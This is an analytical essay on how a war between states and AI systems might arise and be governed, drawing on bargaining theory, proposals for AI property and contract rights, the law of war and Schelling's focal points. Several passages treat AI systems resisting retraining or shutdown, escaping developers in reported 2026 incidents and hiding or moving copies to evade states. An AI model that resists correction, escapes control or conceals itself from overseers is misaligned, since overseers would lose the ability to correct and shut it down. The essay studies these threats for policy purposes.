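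Barnett is right that different values aren't enough to cause a war, but most of the Fearon article he cites in support is about why deals fail. Dai's worry about what AI systems would do later is a worry about a shift in power, which can cause a war even between rational sides. But the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein's reasons for expecting trouble therefore can't show that war is more likely than not.

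The two also disagreed about what happens when one side is much stronger. Barnett thinks the economic models still apply, while Goldstein says they don't apply to a person stepping on an ant-hill. The formula helps explain the disagreement. Suppose an AI system had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy only a thousandth of the pot. A deal would still be possible, but people would keep between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the pot. If the pot were the world's land, 0.2 per cent would be an area about the size of Italy for eight billion people.

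That deal would also disappear if the two sides disagreed about their chances by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Barnett could be right that they would compromise, and the compromise could still be disastrous for nearly everyone. People gain much more from negotiating while they can still do serious damage, or while an AI system still needs them for something.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

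Trade could make an AI system need people. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that governments let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and often have goals that conflict with the public's.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. That gives the system good reason to resist, and resisting would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. In tests, some AI systems have already resisted attempts to change their goals.

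They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a side that attacks alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. A side that attacks gets 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. So both attack and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if neither had attacked.

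Salib and Goldstein argue that two simpler legal changes wouldn't help. Punishing AI systems for bad behaviour would have little effect on a system that already expected people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would be hard for AI systems to trust, because people might withdraw it as the systems became more capable. The right would also benefit AI systems only at people's expense, so people would have little reason to keep it.

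Contracts could make both sides better off by giving each something it values more than what it gives up. People might, for example, give an AI system computing time in exchange for a cure for a type of cancer. Salib and Goldstein rely on billions of small trades like this rather than a contract not to go to war, because if one side broke that contract by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue. The trades would make each side's survival valuable to the other. In the example, if future trade were worth another 4 to each side, peace would be worth 7 and a successful surprise attack would still be worth 5.

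This would make peace possible but not guarantee it. A side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, getting 1 instead of 0. Fearon makes a related point about two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't make them safer, because a dead man can't retaliate. Trade would help only if it were valuable enough that neither side wanted to shoot in the first place.

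Trade hasn't always prevented conflict between people. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled most of Uganda's Asians, who ran much of the country's commerce, and the economy suffered badly. A government might similarly seize the property of rich AI systems because voters resented them, even if that made the country poorer.

The strongest objection is that people might have nothing to sell to AI systems that were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein reply that the two could still trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI-controlled robot could either do 100 units of research or repair 10 machines, while a person could repair 5. The AI system would give up 10 units of research for each machine it repaired, so it would gain by paying a person anything worth less than 10 units to do the repair instead.

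Economists call this comparative advantage. It means that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that a person could live on the wages. If an AI system could build and power another robot for less than it cost to feed and house a worker, it would build the robot. It might also want the land used to grow the worker's food. The argument is therefore most convincing while robots are scarce, as they were in late 2026.

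Trade could also shift power toward AI systems. If people paid them in computing time, or in money that bought chips, each contract would make them a little stronger. Many small payments would be safer than one large one, for the same reason that a state and an AI system might settle a dispute over chips in small steps. But after ten years of profitable trade, a government could find that it could no longer win a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would not prevent every route to catastrophe, and they hope that systems with property and contracts to lose would also be easier to bind by legal duties.

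AXRP's *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, also covers some practical doubts. One is whether a company could profit from an AI system with rights, since the company would no longer own the system's work. Another is how to count AI systems. A thousand copies of one model could be one party to a contract or a thousand, and if one copy broke the contract, a court would have to decide whether the other 999 were responsible.

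## Whether the existing law of war would apply

Applying international law to a war between a nation and an AI system would require deciding whether an AI system can be a party to a war and, if so, whether a thousand copies of it are one party or many. Governments have an official position on AI and the law of war, but they developed it for AI that armies use.

### The official position

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, in Resolution 79/239, that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. That law includes international humanitarian law and the UN Charter, which limits when a state may use force. General Assembly resolutions don't usually bind states, but most governments share this view. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) explains that lawyers call the law "technologically neutral" because the same rules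 apply whatever the weapon. For example, a commander who may not bomb a hospital from an aircraft may not bomb it with an AI-guided drone.

This works well when a state uses AI as a tool. Whether the mistake at Minab began with an analyst or with Maven, the United States had the same duty to check its target. It can be hard to hold people accountable when software behaves unpredictably, but it is still clear which state has the duty.

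The resolution is much less helpful if the AI system is the enemy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) quotes its statement that international law "applies to matters governed by it", which leaves open whether those matters include a fight with an AI system that serves no state. Technological neutrality concerns what a fighter uses, so it does not settle whether an AI system can itself be a fighter.

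### The Tadić test

International humanitarian law applies only during an armed conflict. The usual test for one comes from a 1995 ruling in the case of Duško Tadić at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges held that an armed conflict exists whenever states use armed force against each other, or when there is protracted armed violence between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups within a state. Nobody needs to have declared war.

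If an AI system's attack on another country counted as the act of a state, the situation would easily meet the test for an international armed conflict between the two states, and the Geneva Conventions would apply in full.

If a human armed group used the AI system, judges would ask how long and intense the violence was and how well organised the group was. They usually look for a command structure, a supply of weapons and recruits, discipline, and leaders who can speak for the whole group. AI could allow a loosely organised group to carry out intense violence, a situation judges have rarely had to consider. Ten people with capable software might launch thousands of drones without having a headquarters, ranks or a system of discipline. A court might call them a criminal gang, and the army would then have to follow the rules for policing even if the fighting looked like a war.

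The test is hardest to apply to an AI adversary, because no human controls it.

### When a state answers for an AI system

Legal attribution means treating an act as the act of a state, which differs from identifying who carried out an attack. A state is responsible for what its army and intelligence services do, even when they exceed their orders, but it is responsible for what private people do only in narrower circumstances, such as when they act on its instructions or under its control.

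A state can also become responsible for an act by adopting it afterwards. In 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the occupation became Iran's own act once the country's leaders endorsed it. A government that endorsed an AI system's attack on a rival and helped the attack continue could become responsible in the same way.

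Control is difficult to prove. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had trained, armed and paid the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, but had not directed the operations in which they abused civilians. The court therefore did not treat the abuses as American acts. It still held the United States responsible for supporting the rebels, which was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua.

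Antunes, in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security*, uses the Contras to distinguish operational autonomy, which is having the means to act, from functional autonomy, which is the freedom to decide how to use them. The Contras depended on American weapons but chose what to do with them, so their abuses did not count as American acts.

Antunes wrote in 2023 that an AI weapon could act without further orders but could never depart from its programming, so its behaviour reflected its developers' choices. Those developers are mostly private companies, and a state isn't automatically responsible for what they do. To stop states from escaping responsibility, Antunes would judge them on their decision to deploy the weapon. A state that deployed a system knowing that it might attack civilians would break its own obligations, whoever had written the software.

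The claim about programming is out of date. In several of the 2026 incidents, AI systems worked around restrictions their developers had set. An AI adversary would also have functional autonomy, so by Antunes's reasoning its acts would be even harder to attribute to a state than the Contras' were.

Buchan thinks a state can break the UN Charter's ban on force without meaning to, if it deploys an AI system that uses force and a reasonable state would have expected the harm. Most writers on the subject think a state breaks the ban only if it meant to use force.

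Part of his evidence is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened because the pilots had an outdated map. China said the attack broke international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". This is weak support, since China didn't specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force. Recent government statements about cyberattacks are better evidence. Australia and New Zealand, for example, refer to effects that were "intended or reasonably expected".

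In one of Buchan's examples, a state sends software to secretly copy data from another country's networks, and the software deletes the data or shuts the networks down on its own. He would hold the state responsible if it had deployed the software without being reasonably confident of how it would behave. He would also hold a state responsible if a technician accidentally let a virus like Stuxnet out of a nuclear plant, because a state should expect that a virus might escape.

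Buchan believed that AI could not yet develop attack capabilities it had not been given. Since the escapes of 2026, a government would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape. But Buchan's rule covers only systems that a state deploys. If an AI system escaped from a private company, its attacks would not usually count as acts of the company's home country.

Under the rule, if an AI system escaped from an American military network and attacked Japan, Japan might have a good claim for compensation from the United States even while the two countries were fighting the system together.

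### An AI system that nobody controls

Lewis (2022) argues in *On 'Responsible AI' in War* that international law assumes that humans carry it out. People have to understand what a weapon will do, judge beforehand whether using it is lawful, set limits on its use and investigate afterwards. Courts depend on people too, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings.

Lewis writes about AI that armies use, but his argument has an implication for AI adversaries. The law classifies an armed conflict by its parties, which are states and non-state groups, both made up of people. If an AI system can't be a party, a state fighting one would have no opponent in the legal sense, so the fighting would not count as an armed conflict, however many people died. Similarly, nobody thinks the laws of war applied when Australian soldiers used machine guns in 1932 against emus that were destroying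 crops.

One argument for extending the law is that an AI adversary might have the kind of organization judges look for under the Tadić test. If it ran thousands of copies of itself, it might have better supply, coordination and discipline than most rebel armies, and it could certainly speak with one voice. Governments have also widened the law before. In 1949 they added an article to the Geneva Conventions that sets minimum rules for civil wars and binds rebels who never signed the conventions. They did this to protect people caught in the fighting, who would need the same protection if the attacker were an AI system.

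But rebels are people who can stand trial. No treaty gives duties to an AI system, and no court could try one. If the law were extended to a war with an AI system, it would therefore bind only the state and the people on either side.

Recognising a war would also give the state more freedom to kill. Police may use lethal force only when they have no other way to protect life. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack a military target even if they expect civilians to die, as long as the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose twenty technicians are working in a data centre that an AI adversary controls. Under the law of war, an army might be allowed to bomb the building with the technicians inside if the target were important enough. Under the rules for policing, the government would first have to try to get them out or cut the power. People living or working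 near the AI system's hardware might therefore be safer if the law did not recognise a war.

The narrow view is probably right under the treaties' present wording, which refers throughout to persons and groups of persons. Governments could still follow the law of war as a matter of policy. American forces already have a policy of acting consistently with its basic principles in operations that are not armed conflicts.

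### What would still bind the state

A state fighting an AI adversary would have duties to human beings even if it had none to the AI system. At home, these come mainly from its constitution and from human rights treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not the right to life. A government that blacked out a region to stop an AI system would have to show that the blackout was necessary and do what it could for people who might die without power. The emergency stocks that Gruetzemacher recommends would also help it act lawfully.

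Governments disagree about whether they owe the same duties to people abroad. The United States has long held that the Covenant protects only people who are both on a state's territory and under its jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors the treaty takes a much wider view.

The law of war might still apply to civilians near a foreign data centre, though. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, would regard an American strike on a data centre near Shanghai without China's consent as an armed conflict between the two countries, even if the strike targeted only the AI system. The United States would then have to weigh the harm to civilians in Shanghai and take precautions to reduce it.

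The state whose territory held the hardware would also have duties. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Similarly, a government that knew an AI adversary was running on servers in its country would have to warn the states in danger and probably try to stop the attacks.

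The British navy later swept the mines without Albania's permission, and the court found that this had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Britain had been the victim. A state that wanted to send engineers or soldiers into another country to shut down a data centre would need a better legal argument than Britain had.

### Self-defence

The strongest argument would be self-defence. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The article doesn't specify who must have carried out the attack.

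Governments and judges have argued for decades about whether the right of self-defence applies only when the attacker is a state. After al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence, and many governments supported the American invasion of Afghanistan. But in a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a right against an attack by another state. A year later, the court declined to decide whether the right covers large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

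On the narrow view, a state could rely on Article 51 against an AI adversary only if it could attribute the attack to another state, while on the wider view it probably could do so without that attribution. The article would be easier to extend to AI than the rest of the law of war, because it depends on what the victim has suffered and gives the attacker no rights or duties.

The attack would still have to be serious, because the ICJ treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. The deadly attack on American infrastructure in RAND's exercise would have a good chance of qualifying.

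Attacks that are less physical are harder to classify. Buchan reports that a growing number of states would count a cyberattack as force if it disabled computer networks on a scale comparable to a conventional attack. Only a few would count an operation that crashed a stock market, and he thinks those few are wrong. Victims of the phantasmal war that Zweibelson describes, with its fake videos and financial panic, might therefore have little legal basis for using force on another country's territory.

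States also disagree about what a victim may do when the attacker is in a country that isn't responsible for the attack. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the victim may use force there without permission if the local government won't or can't stop the attacker. The United States relied on this doctrine in 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria. Britain, Australia and Turkey have made similar arguments. Syria objected, and governments including Mexico's and Brazil's have criticised the doctrine as a way around the UN Charter.

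The requirement that self-defence be necessary is older than the UN Charter. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to think.

An AI adversary could create such a need if a government were unable to find its servers, or unwilling to act because the system had behaved well in that country. Victims would normally be expected to ask the government for help first, but an AI system reading the government's messages could see the request and copy itself elsewhere within minutes.

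The doctrine could also justify too much. If copies of the system were running in forty countries and none of those countries could find them all, a victim might claim the right to attack all forty. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, so a missile strike would be unlawful if the local electricity company could cut the power in time. Even so, each of the forty governments might judge an attack on its territory unlawful and claim a right to defend itself.

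A strike on an AI project that had not yet attacked anyone would be even harder to justify. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor, although Israel argued that it was defending itself against a future nuclear weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rival governments to sabotage each other's AI projects. That sabotage would face the same objection if it amounted to force.

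The Security Council could avoid most of these disputes by authorising force itself. It may do so against any threat to international peace, including one that does not come from a state. In 2008, with the consent of Somalia's government, it allowed other countries to pursue pirates into Somali waters. Against an AI adversary, however, the Council might have only hours to act, and the United States, China or Russia could veto the decision.

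### Combatant, civilian or prisoner

In an armed conflict, the law divides people into combatants, whom the enemy may attack, and civilians, whom it may not attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. The law treats AI systems and the computers they run on as objects. An army may attack an object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre running an enemy's drones would normally qualify. If it also held hospital records, the attacker would have to consider the harm to patients.

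Machines don't fit easily into the legal category of combatant. Antunes goes through the conditions that irregular forces must meet: having a responsible commander, wearing a distinctive sign, carrying weapons openly and following the laws of war. A robot could display a painted emblem and a visible gun, and its programmers could try to make it follow the law. But a commander who sends out an AI system may have little control over its choices, and an AI adversary would have no human commander.

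Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *“Embodied AI” and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, ask whether a robot could instead be a civilian. They worry that the present rules could give a robot behaving suspiciously more protection than a person doing the same thing. Soldiers who are unsure whether a normally civilian object has become a military target must presume that it hasn't, but Grimal and Pollard don't think soldiers should have to make the same presumption about a person they suspect of fighting.

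They propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. Soldiers would ask whether the robot was behaving just as a person would, setting aside that it visibly wasn't human. If so, they would apply the rules for a civilian suspected of taking part in the fighting. A smartphone that released malicious code and a driverless truck carrying military supplies would both fail the test, because neither acts independently enough.

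A more advanced robot might count as a civilian. Grimal and Pollard imagine a robot nurse that carries its patient out of a damaged house, sees soldiers approaching, decides that they threaten the patient's life and injures several of them. Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in fighting only if the act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly and is meant to help one side against the other. The nurse hurt the soldiers only to protect its patient, so it might keep its civilian protection even while they shot back.

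Grimal and Pollard limit their argument to robots with bodies. An AI adversary that ran in a data centre and directed ten thousand drones would not behave much like a person, so the comparison would be of little use. Resembling a human being from a distance also seems a poor reason to give something legal protection. If an AI system could suffer, that would be a better reason, whatever it looked like.

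Grimal and Pollard also consider whether a captured robot could be a prisoner of war. The Geneva Conventions forbid scientific experiments on prisoners and require their captors to send them home once the fighting ends. If a robot counted as a prisoner, the ban on experiments might rule out taking its software apart to see how it worked. They suggest this could help stop advanced weapons from spreading. They leave open whether reprogramming a captured robot to change sides would be a war crime.

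The rules on prisoners of war would make little sense for an AI adversary. Capturing a human soldier removes that soldier from the war, but capturing one copy of an AI system leaves all the others fighting. The captured copy might also be a state's best chance of finding a weakness in the rest, but the state could not look for one if it had to treat the copy as a prisoner of war. After the war, there would be no home country to send the copy back to.

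The legal status of people who helped an AI adversary would be clearer. A soldier who kills within the law of war can't be prosecuted for it, because combatants have a right to fight. Someone who joined an AI system's side would normally have no such right, since the system would not be a state with an army. A technician who repaired its servers or guarded its factories could face trial for treason or murder in an ordinary court.

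### The Geneva talks

Governments are working on new rules for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armies already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. It warns that states are loosening these limits on targets and locations.

On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that every country had to consent. Some objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate". Most governments had wanted legally binding rules, but the conference gave no mandate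 for a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The delegates can build on a draft that government experts developed over several years. According to the Lieber Institute, the May 2025 version would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law, including any whose effects operators can't anticipate or control. Other autonomous weapons would need legal review and meaningful human control. The draft places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines.

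There are good reasons to leave machines out. A treaty binds the states that agree to it, and an AI system has no way to sign one. The draft also keeps people responsible at every stage, so a commander cannot blame the weapon for a massacre. Giving weapons duties of their own would make that excuse easier.

Rules for states could still affect a war with an AI adversary. If armies bought only weapons that people could monitor and switch off, an AI system that broke into their networks might find fewer weapons it could use. But the rules would place no restrictions on the AI system itself. The two-year drafting period ends in late 2028, and governments have not yet decided whether the result will be legally binding even on them.

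## Whether either side would keep to limits

Ratifying a treaty has not always determined whether a country kept to its limits in war. The United States did not use poison gas in the Second World War, although it had not ratified the 1925 treaty against it. Germany had ratified the treaties protecting prisoners of war, yet more than three million Soviet prisoners died in its camps. So even if governments extended the law of war to AI systems, each side would still need a reason to obey it.

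### Focal points

Enemies often want to fight less destructively than they could, but they can seldom negotiate limits. The economist Thomas Schelling thought they could sometimes settle on limits without an agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two parachutists who land apart and must find each other without being able to talk. If one had said on the plane that he would head for the highest hill, both would probably go there, even if the other hated climbing. The hill is a focal point, a conspicuous choice that each man makes because he expects the other to make it.

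In war, a focal point is a line that each side expects the other to respect. The Formosa Strait became one after the Chinese civil war, when the Communists held the mainland and the Nationalists held Taiwan. An army that crosses the strait has plainly broken the arrangement, whereas a front line halfway across the island could have moved a mile at a time without any clear violation.

Weapons can provide such lines too. Schelling thinks "no gas" worked in the Second World War partly because it was simple. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and the two sides had no good way to settle them. Similarly, everybody recognizes the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives, even though a small nuclear bomb need not do more damage than a very large load of ordinary ones.

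Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts Schelling's account of the Korean War from *Arms and Influence* (1966). The United States used no nuclear weapons and did not bomb China across the Yalu River, and the other side did not attack American bases in Japan. Within those limits, the armies fought about as fiercely as in the world wars. Schelling thought the war also set a precedent, so an American government that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later would have had a strong reason to use them in Korea, even without a military need.

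He also asked whether a side can respond in kind when its enemy breaks a limit. Japan, for example, used gas repeatedly against China, which had little means of retaliating with gas, but hardly ever against American forces, which had plenty. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, the North could not bomb American cities in return. A limit can survive without this ability to respond, since the United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but something else must then sustain it.

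### Limited and total war as a game

Goldstein uses Schelling's idea to ask whether a war between people and AI systems would stay limited. Each side in a limited war fights for a better settlement, while in a total war each tries to disable the other completely. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a simple game in which each side's result depends on what both do.

| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
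|---|---|---|
| **Fight a limited war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Fight a total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back against an all-out attack gets nothing, so each has to guess what the other will do. Suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability p.

- A limited war is worth 0.4p to it.
- A total war is worth 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p), which is 0.1 + 0.2p.

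Restraint is the better choice only if p, the probability that the other side will also show restraint, is greater than 0.5. If p is 0.6, restraint is worth 0.24 and total war 0.22. If p is 0.4, restraint is worth 0.16 and total war 0.18. Two sides that both wanted a limited war could therefore fight a total one because neither was confident enough that the other would show restraint.

The 50 per cent threshold is based on made-up payoffs, and changing them can move it a long way. If total war would leave each side with a payoff of only 0.01, a 10 per cent chance that the other side will show restraint is enough to make holding back worthwhile. Two countries with large nuclear arsenals are roughly in this position. An AI system with many hidden copies might expect a payoff of 0.3 from total war, and it would then hold back only if it was more than 75 per cent sure that the state would do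 the same.

The game also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. A state might value mutual restraint at only 0.25 because it expects the AI system to use a limited war to grow stronger. Total war would then be the state's better choice whatever the AI system did, and no focal point could keep the war limited. This danger seems more serious than a failure to agree on what the limits are.

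### The missing lines

Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would have few limits to agree on. Human armies spare each other's civilians partly because each side has civilians of its own. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that sparing Soviet cities would give the Soviet Union the strongest possible reason to spare American ones. If an AI adversary killed human civilians, people might have nothing equivalent to threaten, because any general-purpose AI system could join the fighting and none would clearly be a civilian.

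Geography would also make limits harder to keep. An AI system has no territory of its own and may run in data centres inside human cities. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, is in Memphis, where about 600,000 people live. Armies also get weaker the further they are from home, which helps to keep distant countries at peace, but distance hinders software much less. Goldstein adds that the usual categories of weapons might lose their meaning because biological weapons don't harm servers. There would be no earlier wars of this kind to set precedents, and tit for tat works only if each side can respond with something similar to what the other did.

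He is right about germs, which are probably the most worrying case. A state could not answer a man-made epidemic in kind. It could threaten to destroy data centres instead, but Schelling noticed that governments prefer to respond in kind. If the Soviet Union restricted the travel of American diplomats, Americans first thought of restricting Soviet diplomats, and nobody thought of retaliating over fisheries. A matching response makes it obvious what the punishment is for. A state that planned to answer an epidemic with missiles would have to explain the connection beforehand.

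Goldstein dismisses a limit on nuclear weapons too easily, though. He says they may be no more of a threat to AI systems than other weapons are, but a large nuclear war would wreck the power grids and chip factories that both sides need. Not using nuclear weapons is also already the best-known limit in warfare. The state might be more tempted than the AI system to break it, because a high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage electronics.

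### Why armies have kept the rules

Schelling argued mostly from examples. The political scientist James Morrow has tested the importance of retaliation on data from twentieth-century wars between states. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), he used a four-step scale to score how well each side kept the rules on subjects such as gas, prisoners and civilians. In the 947 cases with good enough evidence, 41 per cent of the scores were for full compliance and 6 per cent for frequent major violations.

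The two sides in a war usually behaved alike. In more than 90 per cent of cases, their scores were no more than one step apart. Morrow found few examples of a side that kept the rules while its enemy constantly broke them, and in some of these the restrained side had no means of retaliating. The restrained side apparently chose not to retaliate in only seven cases, all involving the treatment of the wounded.

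Armies followed the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and the rules on civilians worst. Morrow argues that this is because a soldier can't release gas unless his commanders supply it, while anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Crimes by individual soldiers make it hard to tell whether the enemy has abandoned a rule, and revenge can then destroy the rule.

A single AI system running thousands of obedient copies might keep to limits better than a human army. Its copies would not loot or take revenge for a dead friend, so a state could be fairly sure that any violation was deliberate. A loose alliance of different AI systems would probably do worse. The state would also have to restrain its own people, because an AI system might mistake a crowd smashing machines for government policy.

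Treaties made some difference in Morrow's data. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's violations, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Democracies kept the rules better if they had ratified them, perhaps because voters punish leaders who break a public promise. Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record, though partly because of aerial bombing, which has never had a treaty of its own. A democracy fighting an AI adversary would have made no promises to it, and few voters would object to deleting a hostile program.

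About 4 per cent of Germany's Western prisoners died in the Second World War, compared with 57 per cent of its Soviet ones, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book. Under Morrow's theory, the difference arose because the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaty on prisoners. That overstates the treaty's role, because the Nazi leadership planned the eastern campaign as a war of extermination against people it considered inferior. An AI system would have little protection under either explanation, because it has signed no treaty and many people would not think it mattered what happened to it.

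Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the main treaties deliberately killed fewer civilians, even when both sides had signed. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas and wars of conquest. They did so when they thought it would force an early surrender or reduce the enemy's production. Morrow's findings are more favourable to treaties, but the rules on civilians were the worst kept in his data, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

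An AI adversary could have the same motives as human armies for killing civilians. The engineers who could cut off its electricity and the workers who built the state's drones would be obvious targets. Human armies have killed the most civilians in wars that became contests of supply, and a war with an AI system could become one if the system failed to win quickly.

Training and values may restrain soldiers, in addition to fear of retaliation. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, surveyed 1,126 trainee officers in the US Army. After four years at the West Point military academy, cadets put protecting civilians ahead of their own unit's safety. Trainees on programmes that spent much less time on the law of war changed their views little or not at all. Veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan also reported that their units took more care of civilians when their leaders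 talked about ethics, although they were judging their own units. Terry and McQuinn, in *The Roots of Restraint in War*, conclude that teaching soldiers the law works better when combined with the values behind it. They warn that fighting from a distance, through drones or other forces, makes it easier to dehumanise the enemy.

An AI system's closest equivalent to a military academy like West Point is the training its developers give it. If some of that training still guided its behavior, the system might refuse to spread a disease even though nobody could retaliate in kind. But if the system was at war with a state, its training would already have failed in at least one important way, so the state could hardly rely on the rest.

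### Whether an AI system would recognise human lines

Schelling's lines depend on shared knowledge, and today's AI systems have a great deal of it because they learn from human writing, including the Geneva Conventions, histories of Korea and Schelling's books. An AI system could recognize the line at nuclear weapons without feeling any horror of them, as long as it predicted that people would treat the first nuclear explosion as the start of a different kind of war. Goldstein himself cites a 2024 study in which the language model GPT-4 did better than people on most tests of understanding what others believe and want.

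One reader of the online introduction to Goldstein's paper objected that an AI disaster might be more like an earthquake, and nobody can negotiate with an earthquake. That may be true of some disasters, but a system that could plan a war would have to predict its enemy's moves, and that ability is most of what it would need to find a focal point. Researchers could test this by giving Schelling's puzzles to pairs of one person and one AI system.

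People might fail to notice a limit that an AI system was keeping. Suppose the system attacked only computers that controlled weapons. Generals who watched thousands of machines fail within a minute might not see the pattern and might respond with full force. Schelling thought restraint in nuclear war seemed hopeless because the war would be so fast. If each side could destroy only one city a week, leaders would obviously keep talking. An AI system that wanted a limited war might have to fight slowly enough for people to notice its restraint.

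### What a state could spare

A promise to spare something restrains an enemy only if the enemy cares about losing it. Deleting one of ten thousand identical copies would do an AI system almost no harm, so a promise to spare copies would give it little reason to spare people. The last copy would matter much more. A government could promise to store a defeated system instead of erasing it, which is a simple all-or-nothing limit of the kind Schelling recommends. Storage would also be cheap, and in 2025 Anthropic promised to keep every model it had released to the public for as long as the company exists. But a system that wanted to achieve something in the world would gain little from being stored unless it expected somebody to run it again.

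Hardware might work better, because chips are scarce and nearly any goal requires them. The AI system could leave the state's power stations alone as long as the state did not attack certain data centres. Both sides need electricity, so each could retaliate in kind. Such arrangements are weak because, as Posner notes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a government may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, even if the enemy then breaks it too. A country with plenty of food and emergency generators might expect to do better than the AI system if both sides attacked the grid.

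The most valuable concession a state could offer an AI system would be to let it keep running, but the war would often be about whether to allow that. A government determined to shut down every copy could not offer to keep the war limited.

Even then, a state might want to spare part of its enemy for a while. In 1847 the American general Winfield Scott stopped his army outside Mexico City because he feared that the Mexican government would scatter and leave nobody to negotiate with. A state fighting an AI system might need to preserve whichever part could order the rest to stop, and a working connection to it. Schelling recommends arranging before a war who will send and receive messages and what equipment they will use. Plans to cut every network at once would make such communication harder.

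### Three ways to create limits

Goldstein's proposed AI state in Antarctica could also help to keep a war limited, because the fighting could be about its borders. These would be clear, since an ocean surrounds the continent. Data centres there would also give the AI side something to lose, well away from human cities. But a copy of an AI system, unlike an army, could leave unseen through a cable, so the border would mean little unless people could check that no copies were running elsewhere. Governments would also have to change the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military bases there and puts territorial claims on hold.

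His second idea comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that the United States publish a "price list" for the Soviet Union. If Soviet forces invaded a country on the list, the United States would destroy a Soviet city of a stated size. Szilard accepted that the Soviet Union would probably destroy an American city in return, and thought that being willing to lose one would prove American resolve. In Goldstein's version, the list might match each human city with a group of data centres.

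With a list, the state could at least explain in advance why it would answer an epidemic with missiles. The list would not need the AI system's consent, because a proposal that both sides have heard can become a focal point, like the parachutist's hill, if nobody makes another one. But the penalties would be hard to set. Nobody knows how many chips an AI system would consider equivalent to the loss of Lyon, and if the penalty were too small, the system might accept it and attack anyway. It could also move its copies out of the listed data centres before attacking, much faster than a government could evacuate a city. Many of those data centres would belong to human companies and do work that people needed, so the state would also harm itself by destroying them.

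Goldstein's third proposal is to separate civilian from military AI, much as hospitals are marked with a large red cross or crescent on the roof. The marking works because a hospital can't quickly be turned into an artillery battery, but an AI system that schedules surgeries in the morning could be flying drones by the afternoon. To make the division believable, governments would have to separate the hardware too, for example by keeping civilian systems in their own buildings with no connection to weapons and letting inspectors in.

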